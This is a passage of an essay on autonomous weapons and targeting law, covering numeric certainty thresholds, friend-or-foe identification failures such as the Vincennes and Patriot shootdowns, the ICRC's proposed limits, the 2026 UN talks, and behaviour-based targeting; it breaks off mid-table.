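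Geoffrey Corn, another law professor, borrows a scale of proof from American rules on police searches. He would require only reasonable suspicion for military equipment and personnel in a conventional battle, and stronger evidence for objects normally in civilian use. This works less well when software identifies the target, because the software's label also affects which standard applies. If the software mislabels a civilian vehicle as military equipment, it also lowers the standard of proof that might have exposed the mistake.

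### Can a legal standard become a number?

Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, argues that AI will push armed forces to define legal standards numerically. Software can't apply a word such as "doubt" until someone turns it into a parameter. He suggests, for example, that a force might count anything below 80 per cent certainty as doubt, and he thinks this threshold can never be lower than 50 per cent. Similarly, a precaution with less than a 20 per cent chance of preventing civilian harm might not count as "feasible" if it also brought a large military disadvantage. On his account, preset probability thresholds would gradually replace the standard of a reasonable commander acting in good faith.

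Vestner expects the numbers to spread to decisions that involve no AI, since using the same definitions everywhere is simpler for an organisation. He thinks allies who fight together may also come to share them, though states might resist because vague rules leave them more freedom. He describes this process as making the law more "objective". A figure such as 80 per cent is easier to inspect than a commander's sense of what is reasonable, but choosing it is just as much a moral judgment. If the scores are badly calibrated, the force won't be applying the standard it chose.

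Norway's is the only national standard that translates directly into a number, and that number is a minimum. Schmitt would resist translating the others. He argues that forces seldom treat uncertainty as a fixed, measurable threshold, and that attackers should ask whether they are confident enough in the circumstances. A person can make that judgment case by case, but software can vary its threshold only if someone has specified how, perhaps 0.90 in open desert and 0.99 within a kilometre of houses. Vestner allows for thresholds that differ by situation and target, which would preserve part of what Schmitt wants. But the people who set these thresholds, like those who would set the threshold in a proportionality formula, wouldn't know the particular village involved.

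### Who sets the threshold?

No single person has everything the cost rule requires to set a threshold well. A force needs to know how often the software errs at each score, which developers and testers know most about; how common launchers are in the area, which intelligence staff can estimate; and how bad each mistake would be, which commanders and governments are responsible for judging.

Developers often have the most practical influence, because they choose the default threshold and decide whether anyone can change it. Yet the legal duty to verify targets applies to those who plan or decide upon an attack, and a developer working years earlier has probably done neither. Sari notes that the British manual extends responsibility from commanders-in-chief down to individual soldiers, provided they have some discretion over how to carry out the attack. If the developer has locked the threshold,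 the commander may have discretion only over whether, when and where to use the weapon. Trumbull therefore wants developers to build weapons whose settings commanders can adjust, and armed forces to train operators to use them.

Headquarters could set the number through doctrine or rules of engagement, as Vestner suggests. Similarly, before staff consider any particular target, NATO already sets standards for how accurate and recent a sensor's information must be. Governments can also require more certainty than the law does. For counterterrorism strikes outside active war zones, the United States in 2013 required "near certainty" that the target was present and that no non-combatants would die. Software would still have needed a figure, because that standard was expressed only in words.

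Commanders who choose the threshold can use what they know about the village and the launcher. They also have a reason to lower it under pressure, because rockets landing on a town are obvious to everyone, while a mistaken strike on a distant lorry may never be discovered. A government could set a minimum that commanders may raise but not lower. However, this would rule out some strikes that the cost rule might favour, such as one on a launcher that scores 0.88 against a minimum of 0.90 while its crew prepares to fire on a crowded town. To allow such a strike, a force would have to refer these cases to a person with better information than the score.

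The United States is moving towards weapons that would need such thresholds. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine in April 2026 without publishing it. The new text describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them. Thresholds may exist in classified orders or in the settings of particular weapons. If no headquarters has chosen a threshold for a weapon that acts on scores, the weapon will still have one, probably the developer's default.

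## What have friend-or-foe systems shown about machine identification?

Armed forces have relied on electronic systems to recognise friendly aircraft since the Second World War, long before they used machine learning. Official inquiries into some of these systems' worst failures have reconstructed events almost second by second. The inquiries show how people use a machine's identification when they have only minutes to act, which tests on stored pictures cannot show.

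### A question, a reply and a silence

In an identification friend or foe (IFF) system, a ship, aircraft or missile battery transmits a coded radio signal, and a transponder on the other aircraft sends back a coded reply. There are several kinds of code, known as modes. Modes II and IV are military, while military and civilian aircraft both use Mode III. Mode IV is also encrypted, so an enemy without the key shouldn't be able to answer it.

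A valid encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the system has no reply that identifies an enemy. An aircraft that doesn't reply may be an enemy, an airliner, a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder or the wrong code, or a friendly aircraft behind a mountain. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, there were about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile that Patriot air-defence batteries engaged during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If one in a thousand of those flights had failed to reply, they would have outnumbered the missiles by about four to one.

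Two other methods fill part of this gap. In non-cooperative recognition, software compares an aircraft's radar return, shape or transmissions with stored examples, much as it compares a vehicle with a target profile, so the aircraft doesn't need to reply. This can suggest the type of aircraft, but not which side it belongs to. Iran, for instance, flew American-built F-14 fighters. In force tracking, friendly units broadcast their positions over a data link and appear as friends on one another's screens. An empty area on the screen means only that no friendly unit is reporting from there.

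### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz, shot down an airliner with about 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded its radar tracks and the operators' actions at their consoles. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) could therefore compare the system's data with what the crew believed.

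The tapes showed an aircraft climbing steadily inside its assigned airway and transmitting a Mode III code, but the crew thought an Iranian F-14 was diving towards them. The mistake began when an operator selected the airliner on his console as it took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. The zone in which his equipment picked up IFF replies didn't move with the aircraft, and he left it over the airfield for almost 90 seconds. The equipment picked up a Mode II reply, probably from a military aircraft on the ground, since atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far. Intelligence had linked that code with Iranian F-14s, so he announced an F-14.

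The signal was probably genuine, but he had attributed it to the wrong aircraft. Checking the flight schedule might have exposed the mistake, but Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* recounts that a sailor checked it and did not find the flight, partly because the room was dark, the airports were in different time zones and the airliner was late.

Shortly before the launch, another operator began reporting that the aircraft was descending, though the system showed it climbing throughout. Investigators never fully explained the discrepancy. He may have read out the range as if it were the altitude, or, as two medical specialists suggested, stress may have led him to fit the data to the attack he expected. The officer who advised the captain on air threats could have checked the altitude on his console but trusted the report. The ship's large shared displays couldn't show altitude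 in real time. The captain was directing a gun battle and had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire.

The inquiry concluded that the ship's captain might not have fired if he had relied on the Aegis data alone. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the inquiry and doubted that the errors had been decisive. He argued that without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have kept its earlier label, "unidentified assumed hostile", and would still have been flying towards the ship without answering radio warnings. He added that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type.

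The American military was judging its own conduct, so its recommendation to discipline nobody is easier to doubt than its technical findings, which count against the crew. But Crowe's point about the label is sound. Correct data would have weakened the belief that the aircraft was attacking, but it would not have proved that it was an airliner, because military aircraft can transmit Mode III too. Under the default label, the burden was on the aircraft to show that it was harmless, which reverses the presumption of civilian status.

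### The Black Hawks over Iraq

The inquiry into the Vincennes called visual identification the only positive means of telling friendly or commercial aircraft from potentially hostile ones. Six years later, on 14 April 1994, visual identification failed when two American F-15 fighters patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people aboard.

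The timeline in The Virginian-Pilot shows several chances to avoid this. The lead fighter's radar found the helicopters at 40 miles and the pilot queried their IFF, but the helicopters were transmitting the code for Turkish airspace instead of the one for Iraq. The fighter pilots reported the contact to an AWACS, a radar aircraft that monitors the airspace and directs other aircraft. Its crew saw nothing because the helicopters had flown into a mountainous area and dropped off its screens. The helicopters' IFF signals appeared on those screens a few minutes later, but nobody told the fighter pilots.

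The lead pilot then flew past to look, about 1,000 feet to one side and 500 feet above. He was flying at about 450 knots and called the helicopters "Hinds", a Soviet-built type, according to the encyclopedia article *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*. The article says an encrypted query had also failed. The Air Force listed several possible reasons, including a wrong code setting in the fighters and faulty equipment. Nobody had told the pilots that Black Hawks would be in the area, according to The Independent. The missing replies probably made it easier for them to mistake the helicopters for the enemy aircraft they expected.

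### Patriot in 2003

Unlike the machine's data on the Vincennes, which were correct, Patriot's classifications were wrong in two shootings during the invasion of Iraq. Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado that the system had misclassified as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and a US Navy F/A-18 that it had misclassified as a ballistic missile, killing three airmen in total. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army Research Laboratory study of how the Army designed Patriot around its operators, describes both cases.

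IFF should have shown that those labels were wrong. But the Defense Science Board found that Mode IV IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled by the lack of will to fix it. The Register (2004) reports that the British defence ministry linked the shooting of the Tornado to a failure of the aircraft's IFF. The ministry also criticised inexperienced American troops who relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that might have helped them recognise the aircraft.

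The physicist Theodore Postol, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, argued that the crews had no reason to fire at any aeroplane, because the Iraqi air force was grounded. Holding fire against aeroplanes would have been a good rule, but it couldn't help a crew that thought it was looking at a missile. Missiles don't carry transponders, so once a track is labelled a missile, the lack of a reply looks normal to an operator even if the label is wrong.

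The board identified two other shortfalls. Patriot, AWACS and Aegis didn't reliably share what they detected, which left a battery "very much alone". Patriot also worked largely automatically, and its operators had learned to trust the software, an approach better suited to a heavy missile attack than to a sky full of friendly aircraft.

Hawley traces that trust to decisions made years earlier. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but operators' training and procedures never took this into account. Training stressed routine drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key posts. Hawley therefore warns against blaming the crews too much, since they partly did what the Army had taught them.

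He and the board both wanted operators to have more control. More control alone might not have saved either aircraft, since an operator with a wrong label, an unreliable IFF system and a weak link to headquarters has little evidence for overruling the machine. Improving that evidence took a long time. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, reported that trials of Patriot software meant to improve identification and the newer Mode 5 IFF began in September 2016.

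### The Gettysburg and the F-15s over Kuwait

On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18F returning to its aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. The two crew members ejected safely, and a second missile from the cruiser narrowly missed another jet. The Houthis, a Yemeni armed movement, had been firing drones and anti-ship missiles at the American ships, and the Gettysburg's crew mistook the first jet for a Houthi anti-ship missile.

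The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the Navy's investigation. The cruiser's IFF system had been failing intermittently and sometimes showed stale data. Link 16, which friendly aircraft use to share their positions, kept dropping out. An airborne radar aircraft also had problems, and the cruiser had reduced its own radar coverage to let a helicopter land. Crew on earlier watches had noticed the IFF faults, but those on duty during the shootdown didn't know the system wasn't working.

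The Washington Times (2025) reports that the shift changed while the jets were returning. The new operators saw unknown contacts, despite "multiple data points" indicating that the jets were friendly. An operator who knows that IFF is down can disregard a missing reply that they would otherwise treat as a warning.

There were human failures too. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group and had taken no part in planning that day's strikes. Crew members ignored or didn't hear calls to cease fire. *Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025) reports that commanders saw the danger too late to call "Bittersweet", the Navy's code word for possible friendly fire. The investigators held the captain responsible because his decision was wrong given all the information available to him. The Navy also found that the IFF software fault affected other ships,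 and has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

The evidence on the latest case is much thinner. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, three American F-15Es crashed in Kuwait. The US military said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake during an Iranian attack and that all six crew members survived (Schogol, *3 F-15s crash in Kuwait in possible ‘friendly fire’ incident*). First inquiries pointed to a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot who may have misidentified the jets, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Up in the Sky's *Drie Amerikaanse F-15’s verloren door toedoen van één F-18* (2026). The Congressional Research Service counts all three as friendly-fire losses (Valduga, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, 2026). The US military doesn't appear to have published findings on the cause, so suggestions of an IFF fault are still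 speculation.

### Which part failed?

One way to compare the four better-documented cases is by what would have prevented the deaths. Over Iraq in 2003, better perception might have been enough, because Patriot's classification was wrong from the start. On the Vincennes, a better radar would not have helped, because the crew attached a signal to the wrong aircraft and misread an altitude. Both were failures of interpretation, though the consoles made the first mistake easy to make and the second hard to notice.

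In 1994 both the electronic query and the pilot's visual identification failed, but the AWACS screens showed the helicopters' signals before the fighters fired, so a radio call might have made up for both failures. On the Gettysburg, perception had deteriorated and the operators misinterpreted the information they still had. A warning at the change of shift might have prevented the misinterpretation, even if nobody could restore the lost perception.

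In each of the four cases, someone or something in the force had information that might have prevented the shooting, but the person who fired either didn't receive it or wasn't persuaded by it. The information was in the Aegis data, on the AWACS screens, in Patriot's test reports and with the sailors who knew about the faulty IFF. Dividing perception from judgment would make the decision depend on the same kind of connection between machine and person.

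Accident reports call for some caution, because investigators know after a disaster which piece of information to look for. The Navy wrote a 152-page report about the Gettysburg, but no one writes such reports about nights when the correct label arrived in time.

### How many mistakes have these systems prevented?

The Patriot record looks terrible or excellent depending on what the errors are measured against. Two of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units in 2003 (18 per cent) hit friendly aircraft. But coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights, so Patriot shot down about one for every 20,000 flights. The Defense Science Board thought the 60 or so batteries might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. The batteries also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, at least eight of them successfully, and none of the nine caused damage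 or deaths.

Judging by these figures, wrongful shootings were rare, but IFF may not be the reason. Flight plans, agreed corridors and ordinary caution also protect aircraft, and batteries may never have considered firing at most of those flights. None of the inquiries reports how often a crew was ready to shoot but held fire because of a valid reply, which would be a fair measure of IFF's effect.

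According to The War Zone, a working IFF system would have correctly identified the jets in the Gettysburg incident, which is some indirect evidence that IFF prevents shootings. Wrong or missing replies also contributed to the shootings of the Black Hawks and the Tornado. So IFF has probably prevented many more shootings than it has caused, and much of the danger comes from relying on it when it has failed. An earlier Defense Science Board task force, which finished in 1995, saw no crisis in combat identification and thought forces could reduce fratricide but never entirely prevent it.

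Holding fire too readily is also dangerous. In January 2024, a drone killed American troops at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) cites preliminary reports that the defenders may have mistaken it for a returning American drone.

### Civilians have no secret code

IFF works because friendly units share a secret and their force controls who receives it. Civilians can't be protected this way, because if an army gave beacons to every civilian lorry, the enemy could soon put them on rocket launchers. Airliners already carry a civilian version of such a beacon, but the USS Vincennes still shot down Iran Air Flight 655, because the ship's crew knew that an attacker could transmit the same kind of code.

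In ground targeting, machines therefore have to rely mostly on non-cooperative recognition, which makes false alarms a larger problem than in airspace where most aircraft can reply. But ground targeting often has the advantage of more time to decide. The airliner was approaching the Vincennes at five or six miles a minute, and the captain believed he had to defend his ship. A drone crew watching a suspected launcher can often look again or leave.

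The two kinds of mistake also receive very different attention. The inquiry into the Black Hawks filled 25 volumes, with about 700 pieces of supporting evidence, according to a federal audit quoted in US Deadly Events' *Two USAF F-15s Shoot down 2 USA Black Hawks*. A court martial acquitted one officer, and ten others received reprimands or similar letters, according to GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1998), testimony by the same congressional audit office. Civilian deaths can also lead to a detailed inquiry, as they did after the Vincennes shootdown, but those civilians were on a scheduled international flight.

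Even then, the mistake wasn't obvious to the people who had made it. The US Department of Defense record shows that the Vincennes reported within half an hour that it had shot down an F-14. More than nine hours after the launch, the ship was still reporting a descending F-14 that had transmitted Mode II. By then, regional headquarters had learned that Flight 655 was overdue at Dubai. If a drone destroys a lorry carrying pipes, there may be nobody to report the lorry overdue or replay a recording. The army may then record a destroyed launcher and count the false alarm as a correct identification when it calculates the software's accuracy.

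## Would limiting machines to military equipment solve the problem?

One way to protect the lorry carrying pipes would be to let autonomous weapons attack only equipment that civilians don't normally own, such as tanks and warships, and never people. John Canning, an engineer at a US Navy research centre, proposed an early version of this in *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems* (2006). He wanted machines to target machines and people to target people. An armed robot would attack an enemy's weapon rather than the soldier using it, at best disarming the soldier without killing him.

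The ICRC wants similar limits in a treaty. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written for talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), proposes two rules. One would ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profiles represent people. The other would restrict all other autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. These rules are probably stricter than Canning's version. A robot that fired at rifles would be attacking machines in his sense, but because soldiers carry rifles, its target profile would in practice represent a person.

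### The tank and the bus

The ICRC compares a tank with a civilian bus that an army borrows to move soldiers. The bus is a military objective only while the army is using it. If it goes back to carrying passengers after a commander activates a weapon but before the weapon detects it, the strike will hit a civilian object, even though the bus has the same outline and heat signature. A tank's tracks, turret and gun, by contrast, are closely connected with the reason it is lawful to attack, so a machine that recognises them has most of the information needed to judge whether the tank is a lawful target.

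Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose the army uses the bus for two of the twelve hours the weapon is active, and the weapon is equally likely to find the bus at any moment in that time. Even software that never confuses this bus with another would strike it lawfully only one time in six. If one tank in twenty is an abandoned wreck of no military value, software that recognises tanks perfectly would find a lawful target 19 times in 20. Better recognition therefore makes strikes on tanks lawful more often but barely helps with the bus. Objects that are military by purpose are harder still, because the machine would have to work out what the enemy intends to do with them.

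The ICRC also argues that military equipment is usually easier to distinguish from civilian objects. A weapon that searches for the signature of an enemy submarine is unlikely to strike a merchant ship, but one that searches for utility trucks taken over by soldiers could easily strike similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

This claim about appearance is weaker than the claim about status. A common type of rocket launcher is a rack of tubes on the back of a lorry. It is military by nature, but from above, particularly under a tarpaulin, it may look much like a lorry carrying pipes. The proposed rule prevents the mistake about the bus, where the machine identifies the object correctly but gets its status wrong. However, a machine could still mistake a lorry carrying pipes for a rocket launcher.

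### Why the ICRC would exclude people

A person's legal protection can change within seconds. In an ICRC example, a soldier laying down a weapon to surrender and one preparing to shoulder a weapon and fire could look similar once a machine has reduced their movements to sensor data. No sign of surrender is universally agreed. Belgium and France treat a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. A wounded soldier may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently or move towards the enemy to get medical care. Intent can also matter, since a civilian who steals weapons from a base loses protection during the theft if it is meant to help the other side, but not if it is for personal gain.

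A force that used many weapons unable to recognise such cases might leave no survivors, which could breach the ban on fighting without quarter. The ICRC also worries that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire weapons designed to hunt people.

The main precedent for limiting machines to military equipment is the treatment of landmines. In 1997 most states agreed to ban mines that a person sets off, but anti-vehicle mines remained legal. States have likewise banned lasers designed to blind people, but not lasers that damage equipment.

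Autonomous weapons could be considerably less useful if they were banned from targeting people, since much of the fighting in most wars is between soldiers on foot. Armies could still attack those soldiers with other weapons. The ban would matter most where an enemy jams the link between a drone and its pilot, which is also where armies have the strongest reason to want autonomy.

### Crews and surrender

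Most tanks have people inside, so a weapon that may attack tanks but not people will still kill three or four soldiers in many of its successful strikes. This is usually lawful, because the crew are combatants and the proportionality rule mentions only harm to civilians. But it means that limiting machines to equipment answers some objections better than others. Anyone who objects to "death by algorithm", as Heyns does, has as much reason to object on behalf of the crew as on behalf of the infantry walking beside the tank. The crew's deaths matter less to the ICRC's legal argument, because it depends on how hard it is to tell who is protected from attack, and soldiers operating a tank seldom are.

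A tank's crew may be protected from attack if they have stopped the tank and are climbing out with their hands up, or are lying wounded inside one that can no longer move. A soldier who saw this would have to hold fire, but a weapon that recognizes only the shape of a tank would still identify a target. The ICRC wants an operator to supervise the weapon and be able to stop it, which would help if the operator has a clear picture and enough time. In that case the operator's perception protects the crew, not the restriction to equipment. Without an operator, supporters of the restriction have to rely on such cases being uncommon, which is probably true when tanks are advancing in battle but much less so when an army is collapsing.

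### Captured tanks, wrecks and ambulances

Recognising a tank doesn't establish whose it is. Russia and Ukraine both use the Soviet-designed T-72, and each has captured vehicles from the other. A force can reduce the danger to its own crews by tracking its vehicles or by activating the weapon only where it has none. Neither step protects United Nations peacekeepers, who also drive armoured vehicles and aren't lawful targets unless they take part in the fighting. A commander would have to know where they were and keep the weapon away from them.

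A wreck still looks like a tank even though it has probably stopped being a lawful target. Supporters of the rule can reply that striking a wreck in an empty field wastes a missile but harms nobody. In a village, though, the strike could hit children playing on the wreck or people cutting it up for scrap. A force could require a vehicle to be moving or firing before the weapon attacks it, much as the Harpy attacks only radars that are transmitting. This would bring the machine's test closer to the legal one, but the weapon would then ignore a working tank that was parked.

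Armoured ambulances are harder to reconcile with the rule. The ICRC lists armoured personnel carriers among objects that are generally military by nature. But some armies convert them into ambulances, and the American M113 has long had such a version. Attacking these ambulances is forbidden, even though their hulls are almost the same as those of the troop carriers. The visible difference may be a painted red cross, which a heat sensor might not detect and which troops sometimes cover for camouflage.

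The best reply is that commanders don't have to let a weapon attack every kind of target the restriction allows. A commander who knows that the enemy has armoured ambulances can exclude personnel carriers and approve only tanks. Commanders can make similar exclusions when civilian vehicles resemble military ones. The ICRC itself says that activating a weapon against troop carriers would be an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it. These exclusions make the rule safer, but they depend on the commander knowing which vehicles are in the area.

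### The people in the next house

An enemy launcher is military by nature wherever it stands, but even if a machine correctly identifies a working one, destroying it may cause excessive harm to civilians living next door. The ICRC also counts foreseeable indirect harm, so before attacking a tank beside a pumping station, a commander would have to consider everyone who depends on the water.

Its answer is to also restrict autonomous weapons to places where civilians and civilian objects are absent. The force using them would then need a way to know that they are absent. Under this restriction, the limit to military equipment would serve only to reduce the chance that the object struck is civilian, and other rules would have to address the danger to everything around it.

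A critic could add that the limit gives an enemy a reason to use civilian vehicles. A column of borrowed lorries carrying ammunition across an empty desert is a lawful target, but a commander couldn't send an autonomous weapon to find it. The incentive may be small, since armies already have reasons to avoid conspicuous armour, and a commander could still attack the column with other weapons. Still, the rule would forbid some attacks that existing law allows.

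### From incoming missiles to ground vehicles

The ICRC says its restriction reflects what armed forces already do. This is most clearly true of missile defence. An incoming missile has no crew who might surrender, and it can't be an ambulance or belong to a civilian. If it is heading for a ship, the advantage of destroying it is obvious. The defensive gun stays with whatever it protects, and an operator can usually stop it. Identification can still fail, as it did when Patriot labelled two friendly aircraft as missiles, but destroying an actual incoming missile raises few further legal questions.

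Ground vehicles raise nearly all of these problems. Sensor-fused munitions, which the ICRC counts among the autonomous weapons already in use, are an intermediate case. A shell or bomb carries them to where someone suspects there are vehicles, and each munition scans the ground below for a target and fires. The search is short and covers a small area, so there is little time for a crew to surrender or a refugee convoy to arrive. A loitering munition may search a much larger area for much longer.

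The ICRC names offensive loitering munitions, swarms and a widening range of targets among the trends that could erode current limits. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, mentions concerns about weapons with autonomous functions in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. It is hard to establish how far these trends have gone because, as the Turkish broadcaster Anews points out, public information doesn't always show how much people were involved in a particular attack. Decades of experience with missile defence are therefore good evidence that the restriction is workable at sea, but much weaker evidence that it would be enough on a road with mixed traffic.

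### How the rule dropped out of the UN text

The CCW is a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, and its protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) drafted elements of a possible instrument from 2024 to 2026. The group works by consensus, so one state can block a sentence that all the others support.

An earlier draft, discussed by the campaign organisation Article 36, restricted use to objects that are military objectives by nature. The ICRC says the draft of 18 December 2025 also contained the restriction, but its wording was looser. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) refers to "military objects", which is not the term used in Additional Protocol I. The phrase could mean military equipment, which would be close to the ICRC's rule, or any military objective, which would include a hotel full of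 troops and add nothing to existing law. The restriction was only one of several measures that states "should" take, and the draft had no general ban on targeting people.

The draft report of July 2026 left out even this restriction. In August the ICRC said that this omission and the lack of a ban on targeting people significantly undermined the text, and it proposed wording for both rules. It still called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, apparently because it would rather argue for the missing rules later than risk losing the rest.

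Neither rule seems to be in the text adopted in September. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the main changes in a revised draft on 3 September, according to the UN transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The ICRC's two rules were not among them. He had removed a paragraph on making and transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully, because states couldn't agree on how binding its language should sound. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September.

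In den Bosch summarised the adopted text at a preparatory meeting the following week, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He listed a description of autonomous weapons, existing legal prohibitions, a requirement for control and human judgment, measures to reduce risk, and provisions on responsibility. He did not mention limiting targets to military equipment or banning the targeting of people. Austria complained at the same meeting that the group had deleted important paragraphs and that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

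The text, like the June draft, doesn't cover systems if people have determined the specific group of targets. Before the text was final, the chair explained that such a group means something like a particular formation that personnel have identified (United Nations transcript, 4 September). A system that chooses objects from within a category still counts as autonomous. The text therefore still covers the weapon that hunts launchers, even if a commander has approved "mobile rocket launchers" as the category.

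Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep a related safeguard that allows only humans to change a system's target parameters. Without it, a weapon limited to tanks at activation might later target other things.

### What the states want

Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for extra prohibitions or restrictions. It argues that existing law applies fully, that autonomous weapons can have humanitarian advantages, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. The United States also considers existing law sufficient, as bdnews24 (2026) reported in March. Türkiye joined the September consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations. It opposes using the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument, and doesn't want the text to restrict legitimate research or industry.

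Austria wants a binding protocol soon, because it fears that differing national interpretations will weaken the law while the technology spreads. Britain and China both welcomed the September text and wanted further work within the CCW, but neither called for a treaty at that meeting.

The ICRC's legal analysis gives the opponents some support. The ICRC presents its recommendations as grounded in existing law and says a rigorous legal review of a new weapon should already lead to many of these limits. It still wants a treaty because states disagree about what existing law requires, so one army might approve a weapon that another would reject. The opponents can fairly object that a flat restriction to military equipment goes further than the law, as the ammunition column in the desert shows. But they would still have to explain how a commander activating a weapon can know that a borrowed bus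 will be carrying soldiers when the weapon finds it.

Support for a treaty grew during 2026. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. In October, 163 states in a committee of the UN General Assembly backed a call for negotiations. Before the CCW's Review Conference in November, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiating a binding instrument. Around 100 states supported binding rules, according to Khaama Press, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, and the conference needed consensus.

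Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference agreed to "develop" an instrument instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts have a new mandate for 2027 and 2028. Anews reports that they are due to advise states in 2028 on the instrument's legal status, with a binding protocol among the options. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement because a binding treaty remained possible, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

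Supporters could take the negotiations to the General Assembly, where one state can't block them. They might get a treaty with both of the ICRC's rules, but it wouldn't bind states that refused to join. Within the CCW, the new mandate covers both how existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and "other possible measures". The limit to military equipment could fit under either part, but any state that thinks existing law is enough can still block it.

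## Can a machine recognise a person as a target from behaviour?

The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would apply only to autonomous weapons. An army could still use software to suggest which people to attack, and armed forces have chosen people as targets by their behaviour, with or without software, since at least 2008. Suppose the army near the village looks for the rocket launcher's crew instead of the launcher. The crew wear no uniforms and live among the villagers. The launcher is a lawful target because it is a weapon, but whether one of these men is a lawful target depends mostly on his behaviour.

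### When conduct makes someone a target

Whether an army may attack someone who isn't a soldier depends on what that person does. According to a 2019 briefing by Article 36, civilians who take a direct part in hostilities can be attacked only while they are doing so, and members of non-state armed groups can be attacked only if they have a "continuous combat function" (roughly, a lasting role in the fighting). Uniforms help to identify soldiers, but there is often no visible sign that someone belongs to either of these groups.

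The word "direct" separates fighting from helping a war effort. In a lecture reported by the UCLA International Institute (2013), Heller said that people can be targeted for gathering military intelligence in enemy territory, guiding an armed group or supplying ammunition during hostilities, but not merely for recruiting, financing, feeding or housing fighters. So a man who drives to the barn every evening may be a lawful target if he is bringing rockets but not if he is bringing the crew's supper, and the two trips could look identical from a drone.

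Lawyers disagree about where these limits lie. The Israeli military (the IDF) says that anyone identified as a member of an organised armed group is a lawful target, which seems broader than requiring a combat function. A cook enrolled in such a group might be a target under the IDF's wording but a civilian if a combat function is required. Just Security also describes a debate in Israel over killing people because they took part in the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023. According to media reports it cites, the military's lawyers regard lethal force in war as preventive. If they are right, having fought in the past isn't enough by itself to make someone a target, but a record of behaviour can only show what someone has already done.

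### From a routine to a role

Analysts use pattern-of-life analysis to infer a person's role from a record of their movements, contacts and routines. They might learn that a villager visits a barn twice a day, often changes phones and calls a man they already believe to be a rocket gunner. The villager may be part of the rocket crew, or he may be a farmer who owns the barn and is the gunner's brother.

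People have to interpret a record of someone's behaviour at several points before it becomes an identification. They choose which behaviours, such as changing telephones, count as indicators. If software will do the matching, they also choose labelled examples of the people it should look for. Then they decide what a match means, since the person may be behaving like a gunner's brother rather than a gunner.

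Article 36 calls the features a machine can sense "proxy indicators" for a human being, and doubts that they can stand in for legal categories. It says that detecting a firearm would not be enough to make the person holding it a valid target, even when combined with data on clothing, gestures, height and location. Unlike a tank's gun, a rifle is weak evidence of its owner's status in a place where farmers carry rifles.

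### Which behaviour is enough?

The United States has carried out signature strikes, in which drone operators attack people whose names they don't know but whose behaviour fits a "signature" associated with terrorism, sometimes after watching them for days. Heller (2012) writes in *One Hell of a Killing Machine* that the vast majority of American drone attacks were of this kind. He cites a Reuters report that only 8 per cent of some 500 "militants" killed between 2008 and 2010 were leaders or organisers whose identities could have been known beforehand. That figure is consistent with his claim but doesn't prove it, because the Americans could also have known the names of some junior fighters.

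Heller proposes two tests for a signature strike. The behaviour must be legally sufficient to make a person a target, and the evidence must be enough to show that this person engaged in it. In the lecture, he applied the tests to several of the 14 or more signatures he had found. The last column of the table gives examples of other people who might fit each description.

| Signature | Heller's view | Who else might fit |
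|---|---|---|
| Transporting weapons | Can justify an attack | A man with his own rifle, whom Heller excludes because nearly all men in Yemen are armed |
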